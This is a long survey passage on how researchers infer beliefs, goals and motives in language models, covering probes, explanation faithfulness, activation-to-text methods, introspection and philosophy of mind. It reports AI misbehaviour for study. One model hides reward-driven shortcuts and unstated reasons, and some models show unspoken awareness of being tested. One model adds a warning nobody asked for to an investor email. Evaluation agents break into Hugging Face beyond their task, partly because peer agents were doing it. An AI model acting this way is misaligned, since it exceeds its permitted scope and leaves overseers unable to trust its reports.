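Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, do allow false beliefs. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. A neural network learns to infer both preferences and beliefs from their routes. A useful clue is that a pedestrian has stopped going to a place it used to visit often. The network learned from the pedestrians' actual beliefs and preferences, which the researchers knew because they had created the pedestrians. They also assume that every pedestrian acts on a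 belief and a desire, takes a nearly shortest path and keeps the same beliefs throughout. They do not claim that behaviour alone would reveal these states.

Researchers have more options with an artificial agent. They can guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behavior. Ward and colleagues used this test to infer intentions, though it also assumes an optimal agent. Researchers can also tell the agent what to aim for and infer only its beliefs, or examine its internal activity.

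### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) take the second option in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask whether one hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can account for a language model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

Their cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. The model has to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment led to a higher average result. Each case comes with 16 prompts. Three ask how likely something is, and the other 13 ask for a decision. One of these leaves the standard for the decision to the model, and the remaining 12 set it in one of three ways. For example, the model may have to decide about a patient under these instructions:

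- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.
- A bet pays four points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise.

Anyone who maximises expected payoff would say yes in all three cases if the probability of disease is above 20%, and no if it is below.

Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1. The model's stated probability varies randomly around z. For each decision prompt j, the probability that the model says yes is given by

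logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The condition on βⱼ (which is unrelated to the β of inverse planning) means that a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. The value of z at which the model says yes half the time is its effective threshold for that prompt. If α is 1.39 and β is 1, the threshold is 20%, and at z = 50% the model says yes 80% of the time. If α is 4.16 and β is 3, the threshold is the same but the model applies it more strictly, and says yes 98% of the time at z = 50%. These restrictions are important, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

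After fitting the formula on some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z for new cases from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. Predictions were scored by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60–90% of the variance in the answers. Those for the weaker models scored much lower, and accuracy broadly followed general capability. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

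The formula also predicted decisions in situations it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two of the three ways of setting the standard and tested it on the third, then held out domains in the same way, and then held out both at once. For the most capable models, the ordering scores stayed close to 1 and the predictions still explained about 60–80% of the variance. The predictions became much less accurate for weaker models, whose thresholds also depended on the wording. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule.

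This is good evidence that a degree of belief is useful for predicting what capable models will do. It avoids much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because most of the prompts state the goal. But it shows little about what produces the answers, because a medical calculator that computed a risk score and compared it with a threshold would pass the same test. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Whether successful prediction is enough for belief is a philosophical question.

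It is also unclear whether z is a belief of the model or of a single run. Every prompt asks the model to reason before it answers, and the reasoning differs from run to run. For 30 cases in each domain, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five passages of reasoning, then sampled five probability estimates after each. The choice of passage accounted for roughly half of the variation in the estimates for a given case. So "the model believed that the patient was probably ill" may be true of one run and false of another, and an explanation should identify the run it is about.

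### Do the beliefs fit together?

If a model has degrees of belief, we can ask whether it revises them sensibly. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is four times as likely under one hypothesis as under another should multiply the odds in favour of the first by four. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, test this using the probabilities that models give to pieces of text. For example, they measure how far the remark "I prefer reading social observers" shifts a model's prediction of the speaker's favourite author from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen. They compare this shift with the one Bayes' rule requires, given the probability the model assigns to the remark after each author's name.

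The correlation between the two shifts rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. But a high correlation only means that the shifts are roughly proportional, and every model's shifts were too small. In the Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by four only about doubled them. Imran and colleagues tested only fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and they caution that the probability a model assigns to a piece of text may not be the belief that guides its actions.

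*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studies how well a model's belief holds up alongside its other beliefs. A model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but its Oslo belief is more fragile if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The paper uses probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. A belief's stability is the fraction of the model's other non-rejected statements that, when taken as given, leave the model's support for the belief above a threshold.

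Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for medical facts. The strength of a model's belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements had estimated probabilities that met all the conditions for coherence. But the probabilities were usually close, and a typical adjustment of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the domain, would have made them coherent.

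Dies and colleagues then challenged the models' answers three times in conversation, comparing beliefs that the models held equally strongly but with different stability. Support for the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. However, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 of the 36, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. A model can also hold on to a false belief against all the evidence, so stability does not show that a belief is accurate.

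### A new belief or a role?

Smolin and Wilder's method, like tests for lying, relies on a model having the same belief when it answers different prompts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption is risky, because a prompt may give the model new information that changes its belief, or may start a role-play in which the model says things it does not believe.

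Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House. There has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro says that it is, and adds descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. After MASK prompts, Smith and colleagues told the model that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. It nearly always said that it was Gemini.

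Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. It was hard to get Gemini to drop this claim, and they think the prompt really changed its belief about what it was. They doubt that Gemini was only obeying instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. This comparison is some evidence for their view, but "pretend" also implies that the claim is false, so a model that was only obeying instructions might also respond differently to the two prompts.

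If a model said that it was Qwen, the explanation could be that it believed this or that it was playing a part. Asking it again in different words may not show which explanation is right, because a model that is playing a part can also give consistent answers.

### Testing for a goal in a grid world

Simple artificial environments make it easier to combine evidence from behaviour and activations, because researchers know the true state and the best action at each step. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time.

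The model chose good moves less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The moves alone don't show whether the model had a weak preference for the key or was planning badly.

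A bad move may also be a sensible response to a false belief. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The maps were blurred, but they usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of direction.

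This is a reasonable reading, but not the only one. With only four possible moves, some matches will be coincidences. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which is odd if the reconstruction is what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to choosing a single most likely square for the model and for the goal. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps accounted for more moves, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

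### The belief–action gap

A model may also have the right belief and the right goal and still act badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, try to measure this with the same model, in a grid with a key and a locked door. They use probes to estimate a belief q, which gives a probability to each possible state of the grid. They use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate V(s, a), the value to the model of where action a would take it from state s. They then split the shortfall of the chosen action into two parts, where E is the average over states weighted by q:

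- Belief–action gap = maxₐ E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, chosen action)]
- Value of perfect information = E[maxₐ V(s, a)] − maxₐ E[V(s, a)]

Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to being in a square where going left is worth 10 and going right is worth nothing, and 40% to being in a square where the reverse is true. Going left has an expected value of 6, and going right has one of 4. If the model goes right, the belief–action gap is 2, because it had a better option given what it believed. If it had known which square it was in, it could always have got 10, so perfect information is worth another 4, which makes the total shortfall 6.

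Okcu and colleagues compared the actions the model gave when they made it answer immediately with those it gave after reasoning, over 3,194 decisions.

| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. The square the probe rated most likely was the model's true position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning helped in some way other than giving the model a more precise representation of the grid.

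The fall in the gap is hard to interpret. The values were estimated separately for the two stages, and they predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, when guessing among four moves would get 25%. The gap before reasoning may therefore have been large partly because the method failed to identify the model's goals, which would make the model's actions look inconsistent with its beliefs. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Since the whole grid was in the prompt, some of the uncertainty attributed to the model may also come from the probe.

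Other evidence for a gap does not depend on the estimated values. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into it anyway. They also tracked which action the model favoured during its reasoning. The favoured action changed in 682 cases, but any of six reported beliefs about the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of them. So most of these changes did not come from correcting a mistake about the grid, at least as far as the model's reports show.

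### Is the information used?

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a man may want to lose weight but go to the gym only because a friend goes. To test whether a decoded belief affects an action, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the action changes.

Okcu and colleagues found that changing a model's written reasoning had a large effect on which action it chose. They added a sentence identifying the model's second-choice action as the correct one. The model switched to that action every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was 95% or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

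Editing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues chose a place in the reasoning where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model was on an action. Pushing the activations there in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as an equal push in a random direction. Replacing the activations for the last 12 or so words and word fragments of the reasoning with those from another decision produced the other decision's action in at most 20.8% of cases. Arghal and colleagues also found that edits that moved the goal or the model's own position changed its choices only when they altered every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text.

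Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that these failures don't show that the model ignores the information. Their probe detected how settled the model was, not which action it favoured, so it may have pointed them to the wrong place to change the action. The model may also store the same information in several places, in which case editing only one would have little effect.

Sometimes an edit to a model's activations fails because of how it was made. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict the average and spread of the numbers to come. As the average varied, the model's activations traced a curve. To change the model's estimate of the average from 300 to 500, they first moved its activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The average of its predictions shifted, but their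 spread became much too large. Moving the activations along the curve instead shifted the average and kept the spread close to what it should have been.

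## Do a language model's stated reasons match the causes of its behaviour?

A simpler way to find out why a language model acted is to ask it, but this can fail badly with people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

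Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases name a cause that seems likely to produce that sort of behaviour, without having observed the actual cause. An outsider could do the same, and in several experiments observers' guesses closely resembled participants' explanations of their own behaviour. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text in which people give reasons, so it too could produce a plausible reason without access to what caused its answer.

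### Changing the cited factor

A BDI agent's explanations are mostly faithful by construction, in that they name factors that did affect the decision. Researchers often check a language model's explanations with a counterfactual test. They change the factor the model cited, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a loan application is that the applicant has no job, it should be more likely to approve the same application when the applicant has one.

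A failed test doesn't prove that the explanation was false, because a model can have more than one sufficient reason for a decision. The applicant may also have had large debts, which would have been enough for a refusal even without the stated reason, just as Billy's stone would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models design the change themselves. The largest had over 70 billion parameters. Each model first classified a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible to try to flip its own answer, and classified the edited version. The faithfulness score was the share of edits that flipped the answer.

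Larger models did better, scoring 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size. They also made more of their edits in passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. When the researchers told models to identify the reason for their first answer before editing, the edits became smaller and more like what a person would choose, but they flipped the answer less often, so the explanations were less faithful even though they looked more sensible.

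The score is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a review would change almost any competent reader's verdict, so a large model could pass using only general knowledge of reviews.

### The missing date of death

In Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, the experimenter made the change. The "candidates" are possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. One question was which of two films had the director who died later. A small Llama model chose one of six candidate films, and its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death.

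Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. This was false, but the model's stated reason concerned only what the profile left out. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. It kept its original choice when the added sentence was irrelevant, and when Rastogi added either sentence to the profile of a film the model had not mentioned. In this case the stated reason seems to have had some effect on the model's choice.

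The overall results are less clear. When three models chose among four options, the missing fact moved their choices more than an irrelevant sentence did. Among questions where only one of the two sentences drew the model to the edited option, the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The same models showed no clear difference when they had six options. Three other models also showed no clear difference, though that run may have been too small to detect one.

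The strongest result came from tests with six options, in which Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to one option. The sentence attracted the models more when that option was a rival they had named than when it was one they had not mentioned. A small check on one model did not support the possible explanation that models name the rivals they came close to choosing.

Asking a model for a reason also affects whether it gives one that can be tested. In a pilot, models named something missing from a rival option's profile in 20.8% of cases without prompting and in 72.5% when asked, while their accuracy hardly changed. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. The model may have misread the profile and rejected the option because of that false belief, or it may have complained only because it was asked to.

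### Predicting the next answer

The best case for models' explanations comes from a test of whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models, the predictors, then guessed how it would answer about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

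gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation removes a quarter of their errors, a gain of 0.25. Across 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37.

Mayne and colleagues also made the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson's argument calls for, replacing a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that an outsider lacks. It is weaker evidence about causes, because an explanation can reveal a model's general leanings without naming what determined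 a particular decision. For example, a model's mention of a patient's age may indicate that age generally affects its decisions. That helps predict its decision about the next patient, even if chest pain determined this one.

Depending on the model, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one vehicle dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, and its stated reason was that the numbers were equal and it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The stated principle supports going straight in both cases, so it cannot explain why the model swerved.

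This case does not seem to be typical, though it resembles the shoppers and their stockings, or a model hiding a bias. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant facts.

### Why the results differ

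Rastogi tested whether one cited fact affected one choice, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation was informative about nearby cases. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked models' explanations with two published measures of faithfulness and found that such measures can disagree substantially. A claim that a model's explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the test is specified.

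The models differed too. Rastogi used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Mayne and colleagues included some of the strongest available at the time. Size probably explains part of the gap, given the trend in Kalyvas's results. But Mayne and colleagues found a steady improvement with size in only one family of open models, and no clear trend among commercial ones.

Another problem is that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is not definitive (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). Rastogi avoided this by having models always choose the most likely next word, and the models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 checks. Mayne and colleagues took one answer per question, so some of the reversals they counted may have been due to chance.

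### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more likely to show the causes of an answer than an explanation given afterwards, because it can affect the answer. Okcu and colleagues changed a model's action by inserting a sentence into its reasoning. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion when they gave predictors this reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users. Still, a model's action may be determined before it appears in the reasoning, and the reasoning may omit important causes.

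Training can make such omissions more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Experiments can sometimes show that a model has left out a cause of its behaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code to its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number. The added line clearly caused the change, but the model never mentioned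 the reward.

### Turning activations into text

The same researchers, who work at Anthropic, developed a method for finding such unstated factors in a model's activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two further copies of the model:

1. The researchers record an activation from the model as it processes some text.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
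3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow a close match, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 means a perfect match. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

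The scoring does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

Before the main training, both copies learned from summaries by another Claude model, which the researchers had told to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. The researchers admit that this instruction was leading. When a description refers to the model's thoughts, some of that language may come from these summaries.

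The most useful check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the case of the odd number, the descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations. This supports the explanation that it gave even numbers because it represented them as rewarded. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

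In another case, the model had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also indicated that the earlier answer contributed more than the tool's. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

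The method can also detect a suspicion of being tested that the model does not express. The researchers generated descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if any of the 50 did. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the percentage. Researchers cannot directly check what the model believed, so these results show only that the measure changes in the expected direction.

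Descriptions often contain false details. One described a passage as citing a particular Korean chronicle, when the passage was about Korean historical records but did not mention that chronicle. General themes, and claims that recur at several points in the text, are more reliable. The method can also miss things, so an omission is only weak evidence of absence. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it, apparently because 50 points are a small sample of a long response.

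A description can therefore suggest a reason that nobody had thought of and show that the relevant information was probably present, although the verbalizer may also infer information that wasn't there. Like a probe, a description can't show that the information affected the action. That takes an intervention, such as the edit from "reward" to "penalty".

### Can a model report its own activations?

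The verbalizer is a specially trained copy. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic studied whether an ordinary model can report on its own internal activity. Lindsey inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model while it was working and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Lindsey therefore knew the right answer, which experimenters don't in most tests of self-knowledge. Under the most favourable settings, the best models detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and they almost never reported one when nothing had been inserted.

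In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenter put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. If the experimenter had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity and was not just a guess from the text. But the reason it gave was false, since the experimenter had written the word.

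### From transcripts to a motive

Investigators of a real incident usually start with what the agent wrote. Aditya and Gerson show in *Why did my model do that?* that this can mislead them. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email. It gave many reasons, including ethics, the law and the protection of investors.

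Aditya and Gerson removed these reasons from the scenario one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Ethics was not, however, the reason the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other reasons were gone. This is an example of the backup problem, and it shows why researchers need to test reasons in combination.

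The model was also more likely to give the warning to the company's board (88%) than to a regulator (23%) or the company's landlords (11%). Concern about surveillance alone would not explain this pattern. Aditya and Gerson also caution that, with this method, one change to a scenario may alter more than the experimenter intended.

Nobody has yet run such tests on the best-known case, in which AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. METR had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons. An agent could receive more than one label. The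 last column of the table gives a possible experiment for each reason. Researchers would have to run these experiments in a sealed environment.

| Apparent reason | Agents (of 100) | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| To get at the scoring program or learn how it worked | 97 | Tell the agents exactly how the scoring works |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 | Give them these records at the start |
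| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 | Remove the assignment |
| To help other agents | 21 | Make clear that the others have finished |

About 60% of the agents appeared to be motivated mainly by a wish to learn about the scoring. This makes sense because many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they thought the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. The most direct test of this motive would be to tell the agents that OpenAI's version did no such check. If they still joined in at the same rate, curiosity about the scoring was probably not why they joined in, however often they wrote about it.

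One agent acknowledged that the break-in was outside its task and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task and the peers' behaviour are two possible causes, and an experimenter could vary them separately by giving the agent a solvable task or no peers. The influence of other agents may be larger than the labels suggest, since over 90% of the agents already in contact with each other took part. As with Kimi K2.5, how often a reason appears in the text is a poor guide to how much it affects behaviour.

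The labels are uncertain. METR did not have time to check them carefully. It also found that the AI agents doing the analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so they may have repeated stated reasons that they should have questioned.

METR could not run the experiments because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents after the incident, and METR had no access to it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could use, but tests on that model would not establish why the internal model acted as it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct such investigations into agents' motives, or at least review them. Those researchers would need to be able to run the same model again to go beyond what the agents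 wrote.

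## What would make it true that a machine believes or intends something?

Suppose researchers reran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and hardly any joined the break-in after being told how the scoring worked. This would show that information about the scoring affected what they did. It would not settle whether the agents had wanted to learn about the scoring, or had believed that the break-in would help. Philosophers disagree about what could settle this. Some hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour. Others say it must also have the right kind of internal states, and a few doubt that even people have beliefs.

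### What does a thermostat believe?

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) defended one of the most permissive views, that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A legitimate ascription may still be of little use, but it is useful if it helps someone to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

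A thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about other subjects, such as the weather. An engineer can understand how it works without mentioning beliefs.

Ascribing beliefs is more useful for a complicated system, such as a computer that divides its time among many users. If the computer won't run someone's program, it may believe that the user doesn't want the program run, or that the user has no quota left. An engineer can often test these hypotheses without knowing much about how the system works internally.

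McCarthy thought that talk of beliefs would help even someone who had a machine's complete program. The program's current state may be hard to observe, and a simulation may be a billion times too slow. A general statement about what the program does when it believes something can also cover more cases than any number of simulations. These reasons all come from human limitations, as he says, so a critic can accept them and still deny that the machine literally believes anything.

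According to McCarthy, the concept of belief gets its meaning from a rough theory, and ascriptions of belief have to meet that theory's standards. A machine's beliefs should include their own obvious consequences, be mostly consistent, and change sensibly as information arrives. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The ascription should also be economical, which rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone.

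### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes further and defines having beliefs in terms of successful prediction. He describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance is a true believer.

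This is a form of interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis also developed. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of the words together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote his view that what a fully informed interpreter could learn "is all there is to learn". Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about a person and asked which beliefs and desires would make that person most reasonable. (He also thought that beliefs are inner states, namely those that play the causal role people expect of beliefs, so the two camps overlap.)

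One worry about interpretationism is that it makes whether something has beliefs depend on who is observing it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by tracking particles. These Martians would not need the intentional stance, so people might seem to have beliefs only from a human point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, but would miss the fact that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

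In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what it means for a pattern like this to be real. Sending a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is described separately. If ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, apart from a few misprints, one can send the rule and a list of exceptions in far fewer bits. A pattern is real if some such description is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If there are so many misprints that using the rule and listing the exceptions saves no bits, the pattern is no longer there.

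A good illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a configuration of about ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who knew this could predict its next move by looking for a good one, while someone who only applied the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Both would be predicting the same thing, and both would fully know the grid's "physics".

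### Is this too generous?

A lectern stays where it is, as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett does not count it as a believer because we already knew that lecterns don't move, and the intentional stance adds nothing to that knowledge.

The thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett grants it minimal beliefs. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett's rule is never to ascribe more specific content than prediction requires. Since the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, it believes only "that the something is too something", not that the room is too hot.

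Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything but heating, until its states could hardly be about anything else. On this account, belief is a matter of degree.

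Other philosophers add a condition that simple devices don't meet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such views "supplemented" interpretationism, and they count Dennett's among them because he requires the intentional stance to work better than the physical and design stances. Davidson required language, which excludes dogs as well as thermostats.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. In all of them, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. The paper also applies the condition to the thermostat, which fails it because one simple mechanism explains everything that beliefs would explain.

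The unity condition seems the best of these supplements because it depends less on how clever the observer is. It also gives a plausible result for a BDI drone with several goals. The interpreter cycle explains all of the drone's actions, but it doesn't single out those that serve one goal. A program that only plays chess and chooses every move by the same search is a borderline case.

### A machine that looks up its replies

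A further objection is that interpretationism ignores how a system produces its behaviour. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that how a system produces its behaviour matters to whether it is intelligent. In his example, programmers list every possible typed conversation lasting up to an hour and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with whatever the two parties have typed so far, and gives the next reply in it. It could discuss any topic for an hour just by looking up stored replies.

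Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible conversation even though only one was intelligent. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology turned out to be very different from ours, so he doesn't require intelligent beings to work as people do.

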